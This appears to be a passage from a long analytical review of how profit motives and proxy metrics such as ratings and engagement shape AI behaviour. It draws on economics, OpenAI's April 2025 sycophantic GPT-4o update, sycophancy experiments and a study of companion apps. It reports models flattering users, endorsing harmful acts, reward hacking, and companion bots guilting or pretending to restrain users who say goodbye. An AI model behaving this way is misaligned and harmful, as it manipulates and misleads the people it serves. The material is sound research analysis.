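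The difference between 4% and 6% is small, and the breakdown by topic is more informative. Companies published almost as much as the universities on invented facts and coding errors, which customers notice, but far less on misinformation, which mostly harms people other than their customers. One would expect this if sales guided their research. Medicine fits less well, since hospitals are customers too and presumably want reliable models. Companies would have the strongest commercial motive to neglect persuasion and sycophancy, yet their share of the research on those topics was only slightly below their usual share. Strauss and colleagues found no paper from either group on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

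Some of these publication counts are very small, and a company may study a danger without publishing the results. Strauss and colleagues suspect that companies withhold such findings because evidence of bias or manipulation could be used against them in court. The study also leaves out system cards, the documents in which developers report each model's safety tests. Safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers, compared with 12% of the universities'.

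Strauss and colleagues propose commerce as one cause, but they also think that a preoccupation with existential risks such as human extinction drew researchers towards the model itself and away from its everyday uses. The counts cannot separate these two causes. A list of research topics also does not show what a company rewards in training, so the study is better evidence about what companies overlook.

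### Does competition force every firm to follow?

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) state the premise about competition in *Gradual Disempowerment*: as AI improves, decision-makers will face pressure to reduce human involvement, and those who resist "will eventually be displaced by those who do not". For example, a company that has people check every decision would lose business to one that lets its AI systems decide.

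The word "eventually" leaves room for firms to choose differently in the meantime, and AI developers have a lot of freedom to do so. Investors cover about half of OpenAI's spending, so its survival does not depend on customers alone. Anthropic's cash and credit at the end of September would have covered more than sixty years of operating losses at its third-quarter rate, but only about two years of spending commitments at the rate due over the following twelve months. A firm in this position can use a reward signal that loses it some sales, at least until it needs more money from investors.

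Even when a firm faces little competition and could forgo some profit, its managers may not want to. O'Reilly points out that companies pay executives and directors partly in stock options, so the people whose job is to restrain the company get richer when its share price rises. If pay already gives managers a reason to pursue profit, the argument depends little on competition.

In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang asked why Facebook offered no paid version without advertisements. *Ted Chiang gets a ton of economics wrong* (2017), an economist's reply on Digitopoly, argued that Facebook presumably earned more from showing people advertisements than they would pay to avoid them. The economist agreed that Facebook had monopoly power in its main market, though he thought antitrust scrutiny restrained its use. On this account, Facebook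 chose the more profitable option even though it had little to fear from rivals.

States also race each other to develop AI, so a laboratory without customers may still cut corners. Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) points out that politics selects for electability rather than the public good. Taking AI away from companies would therefore change the pressure on developers without removing it.

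### What the premise about the public interest needs

Externalities sometimes put profit in conflict with the public interest, as in Korinek and Balwit's examples, but the argument requires more than occasional conflict. The conflict has to affect how AI systems behave, since overcharging for a good model is a different kind of wrong. It also has to be large enough to matter compared with the good that profitable products do. Finally, laws, reputations and customers have to fail to correct it, and whether they do is an empirical question.

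*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) argues that a gap would remain even if companies absorbed all the harm they now impose on others, because the economy roughly maximises material wealth. Suppose a bank will pay $1,000 for a model that polishes slides, and a village can pay $10 for one that diagnoses crop disease. If the two cost the same to build, developers will build the slide-polishing model, however badly the village needs its crops. The developers fail to build the more valuable system, but that is no reason to think the slide-polishing model will behave badly.

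### Corporations as "slow AIs"

O'Reilly supports the argument by comparing AI systems to the companies that build them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI-run factory that is told to make paperclips and ends up monopolising the world's resources. O'Reilly thinks society has already built such machines by telling corporations to increase profits. One example is Purdue Pharma, which marketed the opioid OxyContin as non-addictive and successfully lobbied regulators to limit the warnings to doctors. The phrase "slow AIs" comes from Charlie Stross, another science-fiction writer. Boing Boing (2017) reported on a talk in which Stross described corporations as machines for maximising one kind of growth, whatever the moral consequences.

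Chiang based the comparison on "insight", the word psychologists use for recognising one's own condition. Elon Musk had described an AI that picks strawberries and covers the Earth in strawberry fields without asking whether this is a good idea. Chiang thought corporations also fail to ask. Their leaders are able to, but under capitalism they are not rewarded for it, and they learn to accept the market's judgment of what is good in place of their own. He concluded that Silicon Valley's fear of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, reflects the conduct of its own companies and is not necessarily evidence of a real threat.

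Some scholars see a close likeness between companies and AI systems. List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* treats both as non-human agents that have goals and raise some of the same regulatory problems. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita, who called the alignment problem "quite similar to the central problem of corporate governance".

Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who wrote the Slate Star Codex post, agreed that companies resemble dangerous AI but rejected Chiang's conclusion. He wrote that everyone at Facebook knows people enjoy seeing their friends offline, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge, and a future AI could be in a similar position. He argued that the resemblance doesn't show that dangerous AI will never exist, just as fusion power plants aren't impossible because they would resemble stars. Alexander added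 that the fear of dangerous AI began with Bostrom, at Oxford, and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and that the technology industry took it up later.

Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* describes how companies differ from superintelligent AI. A company consists of people, who think at human speed and do not all pursue the same goals. An executive may pass up a profit for fear of prosecution, and even a tobacco company's directors would balk at a plan that would kill them. A company also faces rivals, governments and a public at least as intelligent as it is. It can design a better airliner than any single engineer could, because many people can divide the work. But a company the size of Microsoft could not have beaten the world champion at Go in 2010, because it would have played little better than its best player. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) raises a similar objection to giving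 AI systems legal personality, which is that a company's decisions ultimately trace back to human beings.

The comparison is therefore weak evidence about how dangerous a superintelligent AI would be. It is more useful for showing how a financial measure can determine what an organisation full of decent people does, which supports the premise that firms reward what sells.

### From a growth economy to a growth-seeking AI

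O'Neill and colleagues claim that a growth-based economy would train AI to pursue growth, but they don't explain how that goal would get into a model's parameters. O'Reilly leaves out the same step in using the word "inherit." A developer could put the goal there with a reward that rises with sales or GDP, but neither source describes such a reward.

Selection is a more plausible mechanism. If developers keep the versions that sell and train later ones on their replies, models may accumulate whatever behaviour sells, much as OpenAI's models accumulated references to goblins. But a model can sell well without having a goal of selling, just as the game-playing program collected coins without seeking them. Wheat has spread across the world because people profit from growing it, though it has no goals. A firm's sales also differ from economic growth, because a firm can take customers from a rival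 without the economy growing.

O'Neill and colleagues would need to show how pressure on a firm to grow turns into a preference for growth inside its model. One test would be to train similar models with and without commercial selection and see whether the commercially selected ones favour growth when nobody has asked for it.

### Harmful incentives without scheming AI

Many of the differences that Arbital finds between companies and AI come from people who limit the pursuit of profit, such as employees who balk and executives who fear prosecution. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, describes what could follow if AI took over those people's jobs, and its argument does not require an AI with a goal of its own.

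Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present. People steer them deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Less visibly, these systems also depend on people's work. About 60% of US GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending, funded largely by wages, makes up about 70%. A state that relies on taxes from its citizens' labour has a reason to look after them.

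If AI did the work, people would lose their wages, and with them their influence as customers. Strikes would lose their force, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Where markets already reward something harmful, AI systems might pursue the reward more effectively than people do. The companies that gained could spend their profits on influencing policy, which would further weaken the limits on them. Employers would stop training people for jobs they expected AI to take, which would make it harder to keep people in those jobs.

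Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes, neither of which requires AI systems to plot against people. In "relative disempowerment", people stay prosperous but a shrinking share of the economy responds to what they want. In "absolute disempowerment", AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich.

O'Reilly and Chiang start from the premise that companies have already departed from the public interest, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think the gap between the two is still modest and expect AI to widen it. Someone who thinks markets work well today could therefore reject O'Reilly's argument and still accept that of Kulveit and colleagues.

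The forecast depends heavily on whether people's income and influence come from their work. People could instead own shares in AI companies, or vote for redistribution while their votes still count. Kulveit and colleagues accept that such measures might keep people comfortable, but argue that comfortable people can still lose control of the economy. Labour's share of US GDP has stayed stable through more than a century of automation, which offers some reassurance. Kulveit and colleagues respond that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move into more complex ones, while AI may compete with people at almost all mental work. Past data cannot show how far that difference will reduce labour's share.

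### How strong a conclusion follows

The premises do not support the strong conclusion that an AI system's behaviour follows profit, so that anyone who knows what earns its maker money can predict what it will do. The links between profit and behaviour are too loose. Suppose that, across many kinds of behaviour, what a firm rewards has a correlation of 0.7 with what is profitable, and what the model does has a correlation of 0.7 with what the firm rewards. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 is no linear relationship.) If the two mismatches are unrelated, the correlation between behaviour and profit is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. If they work against each other, it can fall to about zero. Judging by the goblins, the true figure may be above 0.49, since firms have most reason to correct the mismatches that annoy their customers.

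A weaker version of the argument is that profit affects AI behaviour where safeguards are soft. A rule against explaining how to make nerve gas is firm because a developer can state it precisely, test it easily and keep it without losing many sales. A rule against flattery is soft because nobody can say exactly where politeness ends, and breaking it may please the customer. *The Profit Alignment Problem* reports a similar pattern in models given profit goals as instructions. The effect appeared only in borderline cases, so its scope was "bounded rather than universal", though the paper adds that these are the cases in which a company's use of AI judgment matters most.

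Researchers can also test the weaker version. If it is right, a model should behave well in clear cases and favour its maker's revenue in doubtful ones, and a more precise rule should reduce that bias.

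## Why a measured target drifts from its purpose

Developers pick proxy metrics such as thumbs-up ratings because they usually rise and fall with usefulness, but training a model to raise the metric can break that link. Economists and management scholars had studied this problem in banks, schools and offices long before anyone trained a language model.

### Goodhart's law and Kerr's folly

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1975). Goodhart (2006) wrote that a pattern observed in statistics "will tend to collapse" once someone tries to use it to control events. Suppose a central bank notices that prices rise whenever a certain kind of bank deposit grows, and it caps those deposits to hold prices down. Savers move their money into accounts that the cap doesn't cover. The capped deposits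 stop growing but prices keep rising, so deposit growth no longer helps to forecast prices. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) traces the later, popular version of the law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to Keith Hoskin and Marilyn Strathern.

Also in 1975, the management scholar Steven Kerr collected cases of organisations that rewarded one kind of behaviour while hoping for another. The updated version, *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), describes an insurance company that wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately. The company measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers who were overpaid usually kept quiet, so the measure mostly caught underpayments. New employees soon learned the office rule: "When in doubt, pay it out!" User ratings of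 a chatbot have the same weakness, because users often don't realise that a pleasant answer is wrong.

Kerr traced such cases partly to managers' preference for simple, objective measures and partly to some work being easier to see than the rest. He also listed hypocrisy, since some organisations get the behaviour they want and only claim to want something else. If a company praises wellbeing and rewards engagement, an outsider can't easily tell whether it chose a poor measure of wellbeing or wanted engagement because it is profitable. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, replied that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals, and may be wise to reward one and hope for the other. That defence works best when something else, such as professional pride or a firm rule, protects the unrewarded goal.

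### A worked example

Suppose a developer has 10 units of effort to divide between making replies pleasant (p) and making them accurate (q). Each extra unit spent on either quality brings less than the one before. Users' benefit is

B = √p + 2√q

and the average rating they give is

M = √p + 0.5√q

Accuracy counts for only a quarter of its true weight in the ratings, because users notice only some errors. Benefit is highest when one more unit of effort would do equal good on either quality. This happens when √q = 2√p, at p = 2 and q = 8. Ratings are highest when √q = 0.5√p, at p = 8 and q = 2.

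| Pleasantness (p) | Accuracy (q) | Rating (M) | Benefit (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1.58 | 6.32 |
| 2 | 8 | 2.83 | 7.07 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.35 | 6.71 |
| 8 | 2 | 3.54 | 5.66 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

A developer that moves from the best split for users to the best split for ratings raises its ratings by 25% but reduces users' benefit by 20%. The first half of the move, from p = 2 to p = 5, brings about three quarters of the gain in ratings and only a quarter of the loss to users.

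Pursuing higher ratings can also improve an assistant. An accurate but curt assistant (p = 0) gets better when its developer starts to care about ratings, and so does one that offers only charm (p = 10). Whether pursuing ratings helps or harms a product can therefore depend on how good it was to begin with.

Technical progress can hide the loss. If the developer has 20 units of effort instead of 10 and splits them 16 to 4, as ratings favour, users' benefit is 8, whereas the best split would have given them 10. Users will still correctly report that the assistant has got better, because 8 is more than any split of the original 10 units could have given them.

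### Why weak incentives can be best

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked how an employer should pay a worker with several tasks when it can measure only some of them. One of their examples is the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill pupils in the skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing.

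Their formal result concerns a building contractor who is renovating a house. The contractor divides time between finishing on schedule, which the owner can measure, and care, courtesy and good advice, which the owner cannot. The owner pays

wage = fixed sum + a × measured timeliness

and has to choose a, the strength of the incentive. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that an hour spent on one task costs the contractor exactly as much as an hour on the other, that the job is worthless without any care, and that the contractor is content to do some work without a bonus. If a is above zero, however slightly, an hour of timeliness pays better than an hour of care. The contractor then puts every hour into timeliness, and the job is worthless. If a is zero, the contractor has no reason to prefer either task and is willing to divide the time as the owner wishes. The best contract is therefore a fixed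 wage.

Under milder assumptions, some bonus is worthwhile, but it should be smaller when the tasks that compete for the same time are harder to measure. A bonus is safer when good work on one task makes the other easier. The employer can also split the job, giving one worker the measurable tasks with strong incentives and another the remaining tasks with a steady wage.

The lesson applies directly to an AI company's staff, for instance to a product team whose bonus depends on engagement. It applies less directly to training, because a model does not choose how hard to work for its pay. But a model does bring habits from pretraining and from examples of good replies, and a strong reward can override them. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, represent this by giving each quality an effective weight:

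effective weight = λ × (weight in the reward) + (1 − λ) × (true weight)

Here λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the reward rather than the developer's real goal drives behaviour. In the worked example, λ = 1 gives the full 20% loss. With λ = 0.5, the effective weight on accuracy is 1.25, the split is about 3.9 to 6.1, and benefit is 2% below its peak. Halving λ therefore removes about nine tenths of the loss. It also leaves ratings 9% lower than they could have been, which is a real disadvantage for the developer if customers compare products by their ratings.

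Wang and Huang prove that a quality outside the evaluation never gets more effort than it should, and usually gets less. They expect the problem to grow as agents gain tools, since each pair of tools can go wrong in combination. If every pair matters, an agent with 10 tools needs 55 checks (10 tools and 45 pairs), and one with 100 tools needs 5,050. A developer that writes five tests per tool would cover 91% of these checks for the smaller agent and 10% for the larger one. But this count treats every check as equally important, and a single test of the final result, such as whether a customer received the right ticket, can catch faults in many combinations.

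### Objectives that leave something out

Even a crude measure of a neglected quality is worth having. In the worked example, accuracy still affects ratings somewhat, so the model keeps a little of it. If users noticed no errors at all, the split with the highest ratings would be p = 10 and q = 0, and users' benefit would fall by 55%.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analysed what happens when an objective omits something a person cares about. In their model, the person wants more of several attributes of the world, but resources are limited, so raising one attribute indefinitely means lowering another. A machine receives an objective that includes only some of these attributes, and it pursues that objective as far as it can.

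Their first theorem states that if the process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value, because as long as any of it is left, the machine can take a little more and use it to increase an attribute that the target includes. The second theorem gives the conditions under which the person's welfare is certain to fall below any given level. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

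One of their examples is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. Suppose the objective includes only revenue and engagement quality, and no attribute can go below zero. Maximizing it raises those two to about 7.1 each and reduces the other two to zero, for a total of 14.1. The loss stops at 29% because of the floor at zero, and it could be unlimited only if some attribute could keep getting worse. Content diversity reaches its minimum when the feed repeats a single video, but harm to a community has no obvious limit.

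People outside the transaction are especially easy to omit from a metric. Fraud victims never rate the chatbot that helped defraud them, so an objective built from user ratings gives their losses no weight. Protecting them requires a separate term in the reward or a rule that overrides the reward.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found two ways to avoid the damage in their model. The machine can leave the omitted attributes unchanged, or people can regularly revise the objective to name whatever matters most at that point. But a machine can hardly avoid disturbing things nobody has listed, and revision works only if the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react.

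Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that reward designers, like people drafting legal contracts, cannot avoid this problem by listing everything in advance. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. People leave such gaps because they cannot foresee every event, drafting takes effort, and some terms are too vague for a court to enforce. Reward designers face similar limits: they overlook side effects, engineering time is expensive, and nobody knows how to teach a machine some goals. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore call misspecified rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

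Incomplete contracts still work because law and custom fill the gaps. A worker hired to move boxes will walk around a vase in the way, even though the contract mentions only boxes. A robot that is rewarded for each box and not penalized for breaking the vase will knock it over. Language models have learned much of this background from text, and most could explain why the vase matters. But a model may still learn to break the vase if training rewards only moving boxes.

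Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also borrow a remedy from economics, "selling the firm to the agent". A company would reward an algorithm for how well the whole company does, as well as for its narrow task. For example, the reward for an algorithm that tags photographs might also depend on advertising revenue, recruitment and bad press. This could bring the algorithm's behavior closer to what the company wants. It would not address harms that never affect the company's accounts, which are the core of economic misalignment.

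### When clicks contradict considered preferences

People also do things they would rather not. A party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips may refill it, even though the guest was hoping the bowl would disappear. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) built a model of online platforms on this example in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. Their user has an impulsive self, which reaches for the next item, and a considered self, whose preferences they treat as the real ones.

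The considered self values each item at v until it has had enough, and values the time each item takes at 1. After every item there is a probability k that it still wants more. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it, but each one has a probability m of tempting the user on to the next. Kleinberg and colleagues call this quality "moreishness". On average,

items per visit = 1/(1 − k) + m/(1 − m)

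net benefit = (v − 1)/(1 − k) − m/(1 − m)

The considered self also decides whether to open the app, and stays away if the net benefit would be negative. With v = 2, three versions of an app might compare as follows.

| Version | k | m | Items per visit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More satisfying | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| More tempting | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |

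An A/B test of session length would give the last two versions the same score, even though one doubles the user's benefit and the other eliminates it. Every change will look like an improvement until the platform makes its content even more tempting and the user abruptly quits.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform wants its users to be happy and uses engagement only as evidence of what they like. Removing the profit motive would therefore not be enough to solve the problem, although a company that sells advertising has less reason to look for the problem. Temptation is not always harmful. In another of their examples, more tempting content is also more enjoyable, and users benefit from it up to a point. Return visits are better evidence than long sessions because, in the model, the considered self chooses whether to come back. But a return visit shows only that the user is no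 worse off for coming, and the user in the last row still returns despite gaining nothing.

### When training on the right objective does worse

Even training an AI system on what people really care about can backfire. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) found cases of this in *Misaligned by Design*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. They trained neural networks to recognise diseases in chest X-rays, assuming that missing a case of pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. One method built this ratio into training. The other trained the network to estimate probabilities and applied the ratio to its estimates afterwards.

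The researchers judged both methods by the 99-to-1 objective. For pneumonia, over five runs, adjusting afterwards gave a 7% lower average loss (the error score that training minimises) and a 6% higher value for the final classifications. The average loss was also lower for every other disease and image category tested. The final classifications improved less, by about 2% for collapsed lungs and not at all for enlarged hearts.

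Autor and colleagues explain the result by separating the network's two jobs, learning how likely a disease is and choosing what to report. Under the 99-to-1 ratio, the best score to report is 92% for a patient with a 10% chance of pneumonia and 99% for a patient with a 50% chance. Telling these patients apart barely improves the network's loss, so training does little to teach it the difference. A network that has to report plain probabilities must learn to distinguish 10% from 50%. The hospital can then act on any probability above 1%, the threshold implied by the 99-to-1 ratio.

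The ratio still has to be used either in training or afterwards. Networks that ignored it at both stages did significantly worse on the 99-to-1 objective than those that trained on it. The experiments covered only classification, so they do not settle how a developer should weigh accuracy against pleasantness in a language model. But they do undermine the assumption that a developer who knows the right trade-off should always write it into the training objective.

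### How large is the drift?

None of these models can measure how much real users lose. In the worked example, the answer depends heavily on one invented number, the weight of accuracy in the ratings.

| Share of accuracy's true weight in the ratings | Users' loss when the developer maximises ratings |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0% |
| 75% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 5% |
| 25% | 20% |
| 0% | 55% |

A developer near the top of this table could pursue high ratings with little harm, while one near the bottom would ruin its product by doing the same. We can't tell from the theory where a particular company belongs in the table.

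How well a score serves its purpose also depends on how its errors are distributed. Suppose a developer tries thousands of versions and releases the one with the highest score, where the score is true quality plus some error. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that if quality and error are independent and both follow bell curves, choosing higher scores keeps raising quality. When quality has three times the variance of the error, each extra point of score brings about 0.75 points of quality on average. But if the errors have a "heavy tail", huge errors are much more common than under a bell curve. For example, a faulty grader might give full marks to an empty file. The top scores then come mostly from errors, and quality stops improving. Quality even falls to its minimum in a case that Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed so that large errors accompany low quality. They note that researchers still need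 to find out how common heavy tails are in real applications.

Developers also rarely push a metric to its limit, because they watch several at once and some customers leave when answers get worse. Measuring the drift in a real product would require a second measure of benefit that is not used in training, such as expert checks on a random sample of answers, taken before and after the developer optimizes for ratings. Companies have the data to do this, but outsiders mostly have to rely on public cases in which a developer trained on users' approval, engagement or leaderboard rank and someone noticed the result.

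## User approval, engagement and leaderboard rank as training targets

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, is the best documented of these cases because the company publicly explained what it had done. OpenAI used users' approval both as a reward signal in training and to help choose which version to release. Training on a metric can give a model a bad habit, while using the same metric in an A/B test can only favour or let through a habit the model already has.

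### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. ChatGPT became noticeably more sycophantic, flattering and agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company responded on Sunday by changing the model's system prompt. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day.

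The update included fresher data, changes to how ChatGPT used its memory of past conversations, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Two changes to a training signal can be harmless separately but harmful together, because training responds to the total score. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 0.80 and a flattering one 0.70, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the developer adds the ratings with a weight of 0.2, the flattering reply gains 0.08 relative to the honest one but still loses 0.10 on the main signal, so training favours honesty. Now suppose another change makes the main signal less sensitive to flattery and cuts that loss to 0.05. Without the ratings, the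 honest reply would still score higher. With both changes, the flattering reply's 0.08 gain exceeds its 0.05 loss, so training starts to favour flattery.

OpenAI's pre-launch checks did not stop the update. The model did well on the company's standard test questions and in an A/B test with a small number of users. OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, but no test in the release process measured it. Some expert testers, who chat with each new model before launch, said this one felt "slightly off", and several were worried about its tone. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the test results and launched the model because users had liked it, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

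For *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, published in The New York Times, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that OpenAI had hired an audience-measurement firm in early 2023 to track how often people used the product, and that some colleagues objected. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure.

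The reporters' most important details about the update come from unnamed employees. Engineers had made many versions of GPT-4o and narrowed them to a handful for A/B testing. Four employees said that users preferred the replies of a version called HH and were more likely to return to it daily. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said the team had found HH "off", and three employees said the team had opened an internal chat channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI's own account confirms the testers' doubts and the good A/B results, and it lists usage patterns among the things such tests measure. The claim that users returned to HH more often comes only from the four employees.

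If those employees are right, the A/B test selected the flattering version. It is less certain that the thumbs-up signal made the model flattering in the first place. When OpenAI withdrew HH, it went back to GG, a version from late March. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. The model was therefore already flattering people before the April update added the signal, so the signal can explain only the increase.

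The company kept GG because it did not want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. A developer that makes many changes in one update cannot easily undo only the bad ones.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, validated users less and pushed back against delusions. Some users found it cold, and some of them campaigned to keep GPT-4o.

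In October, Turley told all staff that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. His message, which four employees with access to OpenAI's internal chat described to the reporters, linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. This target gave staff a reason to prefer whichever version people used most, six months after that preference had misled them. It does not show that anyone put daily use into a reward signal, and a company can also win users with better answers or lower prices.

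OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, replied that the company builds ChatGPT to help users reach their goals, and that it looks at return visits because they show the product is useful. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, return visits are better evidence of benefit than long sessions, but they do not prove it.

The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases don't establish how many of the crises ChatGPT caused. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That would be 560,000 people, but some of them would have been ill without using a chatbot.

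### Do people prefer flattery?

Sycophancy is common well beyond OpenAI's April update. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from seven developers on 3,027 requests for personal advice that Reddit users or professional columnists had already answered. The models endorsed what the person asking had done or planned to do 48% more often than the human advisers did.

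The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. They chose only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average. This result is weaker evidence of flattery than it looks, because the researchers told the models to reply with only one of two verdicts, and a model choosing between them at random would have sided with the writer 50% of the time.

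A third set contained 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as putting a former supervisor's signature on a document. Most replies took no clear position, but among those that did, 47% endorsed the act. The median model gave a clear answer to 1,432 of the statements, so a typical model explicitly endorsed about a tenth of the set.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In one, 804 participants imagined themselves in a quarrel and read an AI reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In another, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their past with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's behaviour as either justified or unjustified. The table compares participants who were told they were right with those who were told they were wrong.

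| Participants' answers | Imagined quarrel | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Quality of the AI's replies | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using the AI again for such questions | 13% higher | 13% higher |

In the remaining experiment, some of the 801 participants were told that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. People trusted the supposed AI less, but its flattery influenced them just as much. In an exploratory analysis of participants' messages to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those who had been criticised apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had been flattered. Participants often described the flattering model as "objective" or "fair".

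A 9% difference in rated quality is small for any one user, but an A/B test on a popular product can easily detect it. A developer that always releases the higher-rated version would therefore tend to pick the more flattering one, as OpenAI did with HH.

However, the experiments probably overstate how much a developer would lose by being honest. They compared a flattering model with one instructed to disapprove, and a good adviser would often do neither. The study had no neutral version because people tended to read neutral replies as agreement. A tactful model that asked about the other person's side might lose fewer users than one that condemned them. Participants also only predicted whether they would come back. The four OpenAI employees' account of HH describes what users actually did, but outsiders cannot check it.

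The same tendency to flatter users appears in models from companies with very different ways of making money, including several that give their models away. None of this shows that any developer intended it. The cause is more likely to be similar training methods than a common plan, because most developers train on people's preferences between replies, and people like agreement. Cheng and colleagues think that this training has probably already shifted models towards appeasing users, and they doubt that market forces alone will correct it.

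The same researchers' preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), lists GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash among the models tested and dates the tests to between March and August 2025. Developers have since replaced most of these models, so the percentages may not hold for the chatbots people use today.

### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

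Companion apps sell conversation with an artificial friend or partner. Their makers earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertisements, so they have a direct interest in long and frequent chats. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied what happens when a user tries to leave. Users said goodbye in 11% to 23% of the earlier chatbot conversations it analysed, and more often in long ones. An app can therefore often detect when a user is about to leave.

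The researchers tested six popular companion apps by having GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye. They collected 200 replies to the goodbye from each app, and two people judged whether each reply was manipulative. Some replies made the user feel guilty for leaving so soon, and others hinted at a secret or claimed that the companion could not live without the user. A few described holding the user back by force.

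| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye | Carried advertising |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% | Yes |
| Talkie | 57% | Yes |
| Replika | 31% | No |
| Character.ai | 26.5% | No |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No |

The average for the first five apps was 37%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, was the only one of the six that sold no premium extras at the time. De Freitas and colleagues conclude that manipulation is not inevitable in this kind of product. But Flourish is a single app, and it differs from the others in its purpose as well as its income. Advertising does not explain the differences well either, since Chai carried ads and had the lowest rate of the five.

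De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies work by building their own companion and having 1,161 adults talk to it for 15 minutes. Each participant then sent a goodbye, received one of six replies, and could leave or keep talking. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read a similar exchange and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Further seconds spent | Intention to give up the app |
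|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.2 | 16 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.6 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 1.6 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.5 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 1.0 | 43 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.9 | 42 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people talking without making the conversation more enjoyable. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the reply that hinted at one more thing. Anger explained part of the effect of the others, because people stayed to object. Three quarters of the participants who wrote back after a manipulative reply repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were polite, even when the program had just pretended to grab them by the arm.

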